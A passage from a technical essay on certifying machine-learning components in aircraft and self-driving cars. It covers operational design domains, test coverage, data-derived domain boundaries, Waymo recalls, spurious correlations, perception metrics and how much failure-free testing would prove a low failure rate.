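PYCASX only partly met three requirements, two of which concern its users: who they are and what their goals are. The component ODD also sets the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, as earlier research on these networks did. Existing collision-avoidance systems are built on the assumption that a pilot takes about five seconds to respond to a first warning. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains about 33 feet a second, so a five-second delay would leave it roughly 170 feet lower than a zero-second reaction time would. Engineers can easily correct the reaction time once they notice the problem.

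It is harder to predict whether pilots will follow the advice at all. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew also descended, as their own system advised. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Both systems had given correct, coordinated advice, but it worked only if both crews followed it. Investigators found that the instructions to crews on how to handle such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory.

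People can also rely on a system too much. Uber's test car in Tempe had an operator who was supposed to watch the road and brake if the software failed. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation can cause. The operator seemed to be an independent safeguard, but that safeguard became weaker the longer the car drove without needing help.

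A ConOps can define what users should do, but developers have to measure how users behave. They could have pilots fly simulated encounters, including some with conflicting instructions, and record how often and how quickly the pilots follow the advice. The developers would need to repeat the measurements in service, because a pilot who has seen fifty false alarms may react differently from one who has just finished training.

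### Lists of conditions

To avoid forgetting physical conditions, engineers use taxonomies, which are structured lists of everything that might matter. Two influential ones for automated driving are the British specification PAS 1883, from 2020, and the international standard ISO 34503, from 2023. They have three main headings:

- scenery, such as types of road, junctions and other fixed features;
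- environmental conditions, such as weather, light and radio connections; and
- dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the vehicle itself.

The developer then marks each condition as included or excluded. Shared headings make it easier to compare two systems and to spot obvious omissions, such as when a car's developer has listed rain but not darkness. But no taxonomy suits every use, and Werner and colleagues consider a universal one infeasible even within aviation.

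Under a convention adopted from ISO 34503, any condition missing from the description is assumed to have no effect on the system, and developers are supposed to confirm that assumption. The runway detector's domain requires clear daylight but does not mention the sun's position. It would therefore include an approach straight into a low sun, on the assumption that glare makes no difference. Werner and colleagues consider a domain complete only if it includes every condition relevant to safety. Reviewers can check the listed conditions against standards, other datasets and expert opinion, but they have no independent list of all the relevant conditions to compare them with.

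### Millions of combinations, or a few dozen tests

Even a complete list of operating conditions would leave the problem of testing their combinations. Suppose a car's domain has ten conditions, such as rain, light and traffic density, and engineers divide each into five levels. That gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Testing each for one minute would take more than 18 years.

Engineers often settle for covering every combination of levels for each pair of conditions, as under EASA's learning assurance. Ten conditions with five levels each form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total. One test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and a few dozen are enough if an algorithm chooses them well.

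There is good support for this shortcut in conventional software. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied software failures in the early 2000s and found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most of them. None of the failures they traced required more than six. The same may not be true of a learned component, and pair coverage tests few of the larger combinations:

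| Conditions considered together | Combinations | Most that 40 tests could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | All |
| 3 | 15,000 | 4,800 (32%) |
| 4 | 131,250 | 8,400 (6%) |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 40 (0.0004%) |

An error that needs a low sun, a wet road and dark clothes all at once could therefore escape all 40 tests.

Testing a combination of conditions also provides less information about a learned component than about ordinary software. Ordinary software usually handles all inputs at the same level in the same way, so one test of "heavy rain at dusk" may represent the rest. But a camera could record countless different images in those conditions, and a detector that fails on 5 percent of them still has a 95 percent chance of passing a single test. Pair coverage is therefore a sensible minimum for variety, but it does not show that the component works throughout its domain.

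### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

Scenario catalogues add what happens over time. Engineers describe a car turning right across a crossing as a cyclist approaches from behind, rather than listing "rain, dusk, junction". They first specify ranges, such as a cyclist's speed of 10 to 30 km/h, then choose exact values for each test. The National Academies consider this a promising way to develop learned components. Engineers would set a separate accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where mistakes do more harm, and collect enough data to meet it. Training could then no longer raise average accuracy by letting accuracy fall in rare situations, provided those situations are in the catalogue.

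ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, addresses missing scenarios. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can respond to known hazardous scenarios by improving the car or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones with long test drives, varied simulations and reports from cars in use. Under the standard, developers need not find every unknown hazard, but they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

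Hazards that developers miss in testing can be frequent together even if each is rare. Suppose a car can meet 1,000 kinds of hazard, each on average once in a million kilometres, and the developers drive a million kilometres to look for them. The chance of missing any particular kind is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent, so they would miss about 368 kinds. Together, those would occur about 368 times in the next million kilometres, or once every 2,700 kilometres, which one car might drive in a few weeks.

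Developers can estimate this rate without knowing what they have missed. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a rule, based on an idea he credited to Alan Turing, that uses the number of kinds seen exactly once. In this example, about 368 kinds would have turned up exactly once in the million kilometres, and the rule correctly predicts about 368 encounters with new kinds in the next million. The estimate helps show how incomplete a catalogue is, but it does not measure how dangerous the missing scenarios are, and it assumes that the car will keep driving in the same kind of traffic.

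### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Another response is to derive the domain from records of actual operation instead of asking experts to list its limits. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for this and tests it on the two collision-avoidance functions in PYCASX.

Their method places a kernel, a smooth bump with a height of 1, around each recorded operating state. For a single quantity such as height difference, the kernel around record xᵢ gives a new state x the score

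αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2wᵢ²)),

where wᵢ is the width of the bump. With several quantities, the exponent contains one such term for each. The score is close to 1 near the record and falls towards 0 further away. The widths depend on the distances between neighbouring records. Records in crowded regions get wide kernels that fill the gaps between them, while an isolated record gets a narrow one, so that a single odd flight does not open up a large region.

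A second formula combines the scores from all N records:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

Suppose a new state is one width away from one record and one and a half widths away from another. Its scores from the two records are 0.61 and 0.32, which combine to 1 − 0.39 × 0.68, or about 0.73. Several moderately close records can therefore place a state inside the domain even if none is close enough to do so alone.

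The state belongs to the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the engineers hold back some records and decide what share of valid states they are willing to exclude by mistake. With 99 held-back records and a maximum share of 10 percent, they use the tenth-lowest score. A new record from the same source then has at most a 10 percent chance of scoring below that threshold. If the engineers also have examples of conditions that must stay outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby kernels until those examples score below a set limit.

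For the collision-avoidance functions, the researchers already knew the correct domain and could check the result against a million test points for each function.

| | Climb and descent advice | Turning advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold for excluding at most 10% of new records | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Accepted points that were inside the correct domain | Over 99% | Over 99% |
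| Points inside the correct domain that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method made few dangerous mistakes but rejected about half of the valid domain, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of it. A monitor based on this boundary would raise many unnecessary alarms if aircraft began to use those parts.

The kernel method was also good at excluding gaps inside the domain. The researchers removed all climb-and-descent records in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and within 8 seconds of their closest approach. A convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses the remaining records, wrongly accepted 55 percent of test points from the removed region. The kernel method accepted 4.2 percent, and 0.55 percent after the researchers marked the region as forbidden.

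Results were weaker for an artificial domain with five quantities and only 1,000 records. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86 percent of the points outside that domain. Calibrated thresholds worked much better, rejecting at least 93.6 percent of outside points in a separate set of tests that included this domain. But an image has thousands of pixels, far more than five quantities, so the results give little reason to expect a similar boundary for raw camera data.

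Christensen and colleagues say their method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The domain would include a dangerous condition that pilots often flew in and exclude a safe one that nobody recorded. They have not tested the method when operation changes after development or when some records are mislabelled. They present the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case and as a supplement to expert judgement.

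Recorded data also cannot supply a quantity that nobody measured. If the records contain speed and height but not ice on the sensor, a flight with an icy sensor gets the same score as one with a clean sensor at the same speed and height. More flights would fill gaps in the recorded speeds and heights, but they would not add ice to the records. Experts would still have to decide what to measure, which is much the same task as writing the taxonomy. It is also unclear whether EASA would accept a component ODD derived this way. Werner and colleagues found its guidance unclear on this point and derived theirs from the system's requirements instead.

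### An assumption that cannot be checked in advance

The National Academies have doubts about both monitors for unfamiliar inputs and learned detectors that check whether a system has left its operating domain. According to Finding 3-7 of their report, both depend on training data that vary in every important way that future unfamiliar or out-of-domain inputs will differ.

Engineers could train a detector to notice unfamiliar vehicles by varying the height, width, colour and speed of the vehicles in its data. It might recognise an unusually tall lorry as unfamiliar. But if the engineers never varied how far a load sticks out behind a vehicle, the detector might treat a van carrying long steel pipes as an ordinary van. Testers who varied only the same four properties would miss the problem.

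Domain descriptions are still useful despite this finding, because engineers can test every condition they have named. But engineers cannot claim that tests before deployment have shown a description to be complete.

### School buses, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's driverless taxis had problems with school buses inside a domain that looks well defined. American law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In October 2025 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

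The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy had been adequate. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency stated that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The query is not a finding against Waymo, and the company says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA has withheld the total, so outsiders cannot calculate whether violations per mile fell.

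Other recalls in 2026 concerned similarly ordinary events. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 30 November Rivers (2026) reported two more recalls in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, each covering all 4,488 vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

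All of these events can happen in ordinary weather and familiar places. If Waymo described its domain only by roads, speeds, light and weather, they would fall inside the domain without appearing in the description. School buses, road closures and police officers also change which rules apply on a street that the car may have driven correctly an hour earlier. This is good evidence that a description based on general conditions can omit situations that matter for safety.

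The school bus case also shows that a more complete description isn't enough. Waymo and NHTSA both knew about the scenario by October 2025, and any later catalogue could have included it. The remaining difficulty was making the cars respond correctly every time. With a complete description of the domain, engineers would know what to test, but the learned components could still fail the test or, worse, pass it and then fail on the street.

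### How complete a narrow domain can be

Defenders of domain descriptions can reply that a robotaxi is close to the hardest case. The National Academies accept that an industrial robot or a warehouse vehicle can have a reasonably predictable environment. Factory operators can keep the lighting constant, paint the floor, fence off the machine and decide which objects come near it. If these controls remove six of the ten conditions in the earlier example, only 5⁴ = 625 combinations remain, and engineers can test each one many times.

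The argument that a component's operational design domain (ODD) can be written down completely is strongest when the component receives only a few measured numbers. For a compressed collision-avoidance table, engineers can list every permitted input and check each output. The component's ODD can then be strictly complete, as long as the surrounding system never passes the component any other input.

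However, when engineers exclude a condition, another person or machine has to keep it out. The factory's description may be complete only while the gate in the fence stays shut. PYCASX's domain excludes aircraft that fail to broadcast their positions, so the system does not have to handle them, but a pilot with a broken transmitter can still fly into the same airspace. The system would not detect that aircraft, and nothing would show that the system had left its domain. Engineers therefore have to ask how likely each assumption is to fail, what would reveal the failure, and what would happen next. Those questions are usually easier to answer for a locked gate than for everything that might appear on a public road.

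A narrow domain also makes a system less useful, so its owner will be tempted to widen it. The runway detector's domain excludes parallel runways, which many large airports have. An airline might accept this restriction for a trial and then ask to lift it. Engineers would then have to revisit the whole description, because conditions that were harmless before can become harmful when runways are parallel. Haze, for example, might leave a runway visible but hide the markings that distinguish the left runway from the right.

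A nearly complete description is realistic when the operator controls what enters the area, or when the component has few, measurable inputs. It is much less realistic for cameras in public places, where the operator cannot control what appears in front of them. For these systems, developers can make the description more useful by recording how they searched for missing conditions, how often they still find new ones, and who will restrict the system's use when that happens.

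## Can requirements and data be checked against the real need?

Even with a complete description of where a car will drive, engineers need requirements that define the correct output of its pedestrian detector. They also have to validate those requirements by checking that a detector that meets them would keep people safe. Both steps are difficult for a learned component because much of the requirement consists of examples.

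### Trying to define a pedestrian

An engineer might define a pedestrian as an upright human figure on two legs, between one and two metres tall. This definition leaves out wheelchair users, toddlers and anyone bending down, but it includes statues and shop-window mannequins. Each correction raises new doubtful cases, such as a person halfway out of a parked car.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", an idea they credit to earlier work by Bernd Spanfelner and colleagues. They cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that examples are needed for the rest. Engineers can still write partial rules, such as one that discards any detected "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall.

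For everything else, developers collect images and people label them. How the labellers classify the person halfway out of the car then becomes part of the requirement, even if no safety engineer sees it. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the resulting model as a "learned specification derived from data" and notes that the system can behave incorrectly even when its code is correct.

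The National Academies add that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety therefore depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. The assumption is reasonable for a person 20 metres away if the training images show similar people at 10 and 30 metres. For a person lying under a blanket, it is much less clear which training examples the image falls between.

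### Where ISO 26262 stops fitting

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions, assumes that developers fully specify each component and can check each step of the design against its specification. Salay and colleagues found five places in the standard where a learned component would need different treatment from ordinary software.

| Area | Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Drivers may overestimate the system and stop paying attention, although nothing has malfunctioned | Widen the definition of a hazard |
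| Faults | Errors can come from the training set, the learning algorithm or the network's structure | Require fault-finding tools designed for learning |
| Training sets | Incomplete examples replace a full specification | Accept partial specifications for perception and set requirements for the data |
| Extent of learning | One network that turns camera images into steering has no stable parts to inspect | Use learning only inside individual components |
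| Required techniques | About 40 percent of the techniques for individual software units do not apply | Specify the purpose of each technique instead of its details |

The 40 percent figure overstates the problem. One of the techniques that doesn't apply is a ban on reusing variable names, which a network doesn't need because it has no variable names. The problem with training sets is more serious because it stops engineers from tracing a hazard to the behaviour that prevents it.

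According to Salay and colleagues, engineers can completely state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard. They can also write detailed requirements for the data and check the images against them. But they cannot show that a model trained on those images will identify pedestrians. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement, adapting the text and proposing additions to fill gaps.

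### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes the wider problem as a "semantic gap" between intended and specified behaviour. It traces the gap to complex and changing surroundings, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A human driver fills in whatever the instructions leave out. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London, which people can do without being told every detail. When a machine drives, its developers must decide those details in advance or leave them to the machine.

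Burton and colleagues argue that the gap remains when developers show a network what they want instead of writing it down. Developers no longer have to derive a full specification, but they now have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In the paper's example, a network rates an object as 83 percent likely to be a pedestrian, then rates it in the next, almost identical frame as 26 percent likely to be a person and 67 percent likely to be a road sign.

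Later work has kept the distinction between intended and specified behaviour. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and concluded that a specification now has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. They credit ISO 21448, the standard on hazards without a malfunction, with drawing attention to algorithms that work as trained but not as intended. They also describe the FAA's "Overarching Properties", an alternative to DO-178C under which a developer would have to show three things:

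- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation matches the defined behaviour in foreseeable conditions.
- **Acceptability:** anything in the implementation beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety.

This separates validation from verification more clearly than a list of techniques does. But Tambon and colleagues noted that it lacked a clear checklist and did not seem to be widely used.

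Developers often discover the gap after deployment. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that they usually respond by adding functions, such as software that recognises sirens and works out where they are coming from. Waymo's repeated recalls fit this pattern. Each addition can fix a real fault, but it does not help developers identify other expectations they have overlooked.

### How a classifier can score 98 percent by looking at the snow

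A model can also match its data very well and still have learned the wrong task. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a cue, which engineers call a shortcut or spurious correlation, works in the collected images but isn't reliably connected to the right answer.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs:

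| | Snow in the background | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Dogs | 10 | 490 | 500 |

A classifier that answers "bear" whenever it detects snow, and "dog" otherwise, correctly labels 980 of the 1,000 photographs, an accuracy of 98 percent. Yet it mislabels all 10 photographs of bears without snow. A hiker warning system built on this classifier would miss every bear in summer.

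More photographs from the same source would not reveal the problem. With 100,000 of them, the score would still be about 98 percent, and the engineers would only be more confident in it. Keeping the training and test images separate, as EASA requires, would not help either if the same photographers had supplied both. The test measures how well the classifier handles this collection of photographs, but the hikers need to know whether it recognises bears.

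The collection would even pass some sensible variety checks. Half the photographs show bears, half show snow, and every combination of animal and background appears. Reviewers would notice the imbalance only if they had a reason to compare animals with backgrounds and counted the photographs in each combination.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Even without shortcuts, a detector's score may not measure what the rest of the car needs. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that standard scores penalise a detector as much for missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as for missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They propose measuring how hard the car would have to brake because of each error.

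For a stationary object in the car's path, the calculation is simple. If the car is travelling at speed v, responds after a time t, and is a distance R from the object when the detector finally reports it, it has to brake at a rate of

v² / (2(R − vt)).

The car from the earlier examples has a response time of half a second and can slow by 7 metres per second every second.

| Speed | Distance when first reported | Braking needed (m/s²) | Result |
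|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 60 m | 1.8 | Gentle stop |
| 50 km/h | 25 m | 5.3 | Hard stop |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 12.0 | Collision |
| 30 km/h | 15 m | 3.2 | Moderate stop |
| 100 km/h | 60 m | 8.4 | Collision |

A late report at 15 metres is therefore harmless at one speed and possibly fatal at another. How long the detector misses an object also matters. Suppose a detector examines ten frames a second and misses an object in 20 of 100 frames, so it scores 80 percent however the misses are distributed. If the misses are scattered singly, each delays the report by a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. If all 20 come in a row, the car travels 28 metres without a report.

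The effect of a false alarm also depends on how long it lasts. In one recorded drive, a tracker reported a nonexistent object ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Kaul and colleagues calculate that the resulting braking would never have been severe but would have slowed the car by a total of about 26 km/h.

Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on two collections of recorded drives and found that 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below their chosen thresholds for critical errors. On one collection, one system produced more phantom cars than another (40,172 compared with 36,239) but called for about a third less unnecessary braking in total. The order reversed on the other collection, so the result does not establish which system is better. The method also ignores lanes, and about 90 percent of the missed cars it rated critical on one collection were not in the car's path. Kaul and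 colleagues recommend the method for finding errors worth investigating but say it is not suitable for safety certification. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes a similar approach, adding an object's relevance and the time taken to detect it to the usual measures of quality.

### Comparing detector scores with collisions

Schreier, Renz and colleagues tested whether ordinary scores are misleading in practice in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They trained 16 detectors and put each into the same simulated car, leaving the tracking and planning software unchanged. With each detector, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through six simulated towns. The researchers then compared the detectors' scores with how the car drove.

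The standard score, average precision, combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Its correlation with the number of collisions was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised this to 0.955. Surprisingly, two scores based on how detection errors changed the car's planned path had lower correlations, 0.77 and 0.65.

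This is good evidence that component scores reveal at least something about the system. Calculating them took about four minutes, while testing one detector by driving took three days. But the 16 detectors were eight designs, each saved halfway through training and again at the end to make the results more varied, and it is easier to predict differences between mediocre and good detectors than between several good ones. Schreier and colleagues also caution that they used only one planner and that another might depend on different information. A high correlation helps a developer rank detectors, but an authority cannot tell from it whether the best one is safe enough.

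The evidence for ordinary scores was weaker in another simulation. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.70 between average precision and collision rate, compared with 0.925 for their own score, which treats errors differently depending on their direction. If a detector places a lorry two metres too far away, the car may brake too late, whereas placing it two metres too close usually just makes the car cautious.

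Liao and colleagues then retrained a driving model to pay more attention to the parts of objects nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, its standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5 percent, but its collision rate on a benchmark of recorded drives fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent. A developer who chose between the two versions by detection score would have picked the one with more collisions.

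Scores for complete driving models have the same weakness. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight methods and found no significant correlation between how closely a model's path matched a recorded one and how well the model drove in simulation. A score that took safety into account correlated with simulated driving performance at 0.90, though eight methods are too few to establish that figure precisely.

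Most perception errors may have no serious consequences. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) examined 1,200 simulated drives for the effects of perception weaknesses and found 11 that ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or the wrong destination. So if a requirement called for reducing all errors equally, developers would put much of their effort into errors that hardly matter.

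### Requirements for the data

If examples act as the specification, engineers can at least write requirements for them. In Finding 3-4, the National Academies call for requirements for how much training data a component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. For a pedestrian detector, the dimensions could include height, posture, clothing, distance, lighting and how much of the person is hidden. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* adds sources, access rights, freshness and quality thresholds, and treats each as an obligation that developers can test. A NASA group similarly asked for data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate.

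To decide how much data to require, designers can train the component on progressively larger datasets and plot how its accuracy improves. Suppose its error rate is 8 percent with 10,000 images and halves each time the dataset grows tenfold. It would then need 10 million images to reach 1 percent. Designers who discover this early may decide to accept 2 percent and add a radar. The National Academies describe the accuracy target as a trade-off of this kind, between the cost of data, the remaining errors and the cost of handling them elsewhere. The safety assessment has to confirm that the target is strict enough, because the curve shows only how much data each level of accuracy requires.

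For the bear photographs, "Half the images must contain snow" would be a bad requirement because the flawed collection would meet it. The collection would fail a requirement for "at least 200 images of bears without snow", but an engineer would have to think of that combination.

### Independent teams

The National Academies' proposal for independent requirements and test data could help, because an engineer from another team might think of a condition that the first team missed. Engineers could also estimate how many conditions all the teams have missed, using a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team lists 40 important conditions, another lists 50, and 32 appear on both lists. The second team found 32 of the first team's 40, or 80 percent. If it also found 80 percent of all the important conditions, there are about 50 / 0.8 ≈ 62 of them. The two lists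 together contain 58, so both teams missed about four.

This estimate assumes that the teams overlook different things. If both teams work for the same company and their members grew up in places without snow, both may forget to list snow, and the close agreement between their lists would be falsely reassuring.

### Looking for shortcuts

Finding 3-6 states that engineers need to test components for spurious correlations, which will require better test data and better tools for explaining a model's answers. Mutation tests change something that should not affect the answer. In the bear example, engineers could swap the backgrounds, putting the animals from snowy photographs on grass and the others on snow. The classifier's accuracy would fall from 98 percent to 2 percent, whereas the accuracy of a classifier that recognised the animals would barely change.

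Explanation tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. If they highlight the ground, the engineers have found the shortcut without having to suspect snow beforehand. But a highlight on the animal would not prove that the classifier had learned the animal's shape, because the classifier might be relying on the dogs' collars.

Separate accuracy targets for each scenario would also expose the shortcut, as long as "bear without snow" is one of the scenarios. Finding 3-8 calls for verified accuracy throughout the operational domain. It attributes the shortcomings of current components to statistical methods that give rare events too little weight. Developers can counter this by weighting errors in important scenarios more heavily during training. If each of the 20 exceptional photographs counted 49 times, they would carry as much weight as the other 980 together, and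 the snow rule would score only 50 percent. But a network could memorise 20 photographs, so the developers would also need more of them.

The National Academies propose these remedies but report no trials of them. The retraining by Liao and colleagues gives some support for penalizing dangerous errors more heavily, but it covered only one driving model and one kind of error.

### Testing the specification or only the model

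Many of the proposals can show that a model fails its specification, but few can show that the specification itself is wrong.

| Remedy | Does it test the specification? | Does it test the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements with stated dimensions | No, they are part of the specification | No, but reviewers can check the dataset against them |
| Requirements from several independent teams | Yes, where the teams disagree | No |
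| Test data from a separate team | Partly, if the team chose its own conditions | Yes |
| Accuracy targets for each scenario | No | Yes |
| Mutation tests | No | Yes |
| Explanation tools | Only if they reveal a cue that nobody had considered | Yes |
| Trials of the whole system | Yes, if testers look for harm as well as wrong labels | Only together with the other parts |

Industry currently relies heavily on documents for validation. In Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, engineers validate a learned component's requirements mainly by reviewing them, analyzing them and tracing them to higher-level requirements, and use tests to verify the model. They also use the component's operational design domain (ODD) to align the data with the intended function. These reviews can catch contradictions and omissions, but if the higher-level requirements misrepresent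 what users need, the component's requirements can match them perfectly and repeat the error.

Researchers are trying to derive the component's requirements from the behaviour of the whole system instead. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which list the outputs a perception component may give for each true state of the system. Engineers define each contract for a particular control system and the set of states that system must stay in. For the runway detector, a contract might allow a position error of 20 metres two miles out but only 2 metres near the ground, depending on what the autopilot can correct. The contract doesn't have to define a runway in pixels. Engineers still have to show that the real detector meets the contract, and the contract may cover only some environments.

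Simulation can also check a component against the need more directly. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a learned pedestrian detector connected to a conventional braking controller. Engineers vary the weather and the pedestrian's characteristics, distance and direction, and look for situations where the complete system violates a safety requirement. Such a trial can show that a detector meets its specification but reports children too late for the car to stop, although it cannot reveal a need that nobody has built into the simulator or its requirements.

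Large general-purpose models might help people think of such needs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes using them to suggest requirements and scenarios, which engineers would then examine through consistency checks, experiments and human review. For example, a model could list circumstances that change the meaning of "maintain a safe distance". This could widen the search for needs, but someone would still have to compare each suggestion with what users need.

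Developers also have to repeat the comparison as the system changes. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers who work on perception for vehicles. The interviewees said that models and sensors changed faster than the documents, and that updates arrived faster than teams could validate them. Sixteen interviews centred on the Swedish car industry cannot establish how common these problems are. If a team extends its detector to predict where pedestrians will walk but doesn't update the written requirements, the detector can pass every required test without anyone having checked its predictions.

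## How much testing would establish an acceptable failure rate?

Suppose engineers trust a requirement, such as that a pedestrian detector may report late in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. They still have to show that the detector meets it. They can run tests and count failures, but the lower the allowed failure rate, the more tests they need.

### The failure-free test

Let p be the probability that a system fails in a single trial, which can be an encounter, a mile or an hour. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want this chance to be at most 5 percent, so that a system with a failure rate of p or worse is unlikely to pass by luck:

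(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. Testers therefore need about 3/p failure-free trials to claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p.

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 late report in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 encounters |
| At most 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013 | 3.9 million miles |
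| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013 | 275 million miles |
| At most 1 failure in 100,000 flight hours (major) | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| At most 1 failure in 10 million flight hours (hazardous) | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |
| At most 1 failure in a billion flight hours (catastrophic) | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

These figures are the best case because they assume that no failures occur during the test. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to 6.3/p. A single death would increase the 275 million miles to about 435 million. The formula also assumes that the test has the same mix of conditions as real use and that nobody changes the system before the test ends.

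Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable. Even at that rate, a single critical system has about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

### Why debugging does not shorten the wait

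NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, a target ten times stricter than the one in the table. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

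Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to examine whether developers could save time by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

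Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Its testers needed almost 12 times as much running time to make the average time between failures 3.6 times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out only by running the program for a long time again.

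In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars 400 years.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion among safety engineers, pointed out that the size of the fleet is an assumption. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a company with that many cars on public roads has already deployed them. Data from a large fleet can be used to measure how safe the cars were after deployment, which is less useful to an authority deciding whether to allow them.

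### How conventional software avoided the requirement

Aircraft have carried critical software for decades without the 340,000 years of testing needed to establish an acceptable failure rate. Numerical limits on software errors were considered for the aviation software standard but left out because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". Regulators accepted evidence of a disciplined process instead of a measured failure rate.

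Littlewood and Strigini were unhappy with this solution. If a risk assessment allows one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, they argue, that limit should include failures caused by design errors. They also calculated how little a good process proves about the next product. Suppose a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and an assessor started with no opinion about it. The probability that it succeeds again is then

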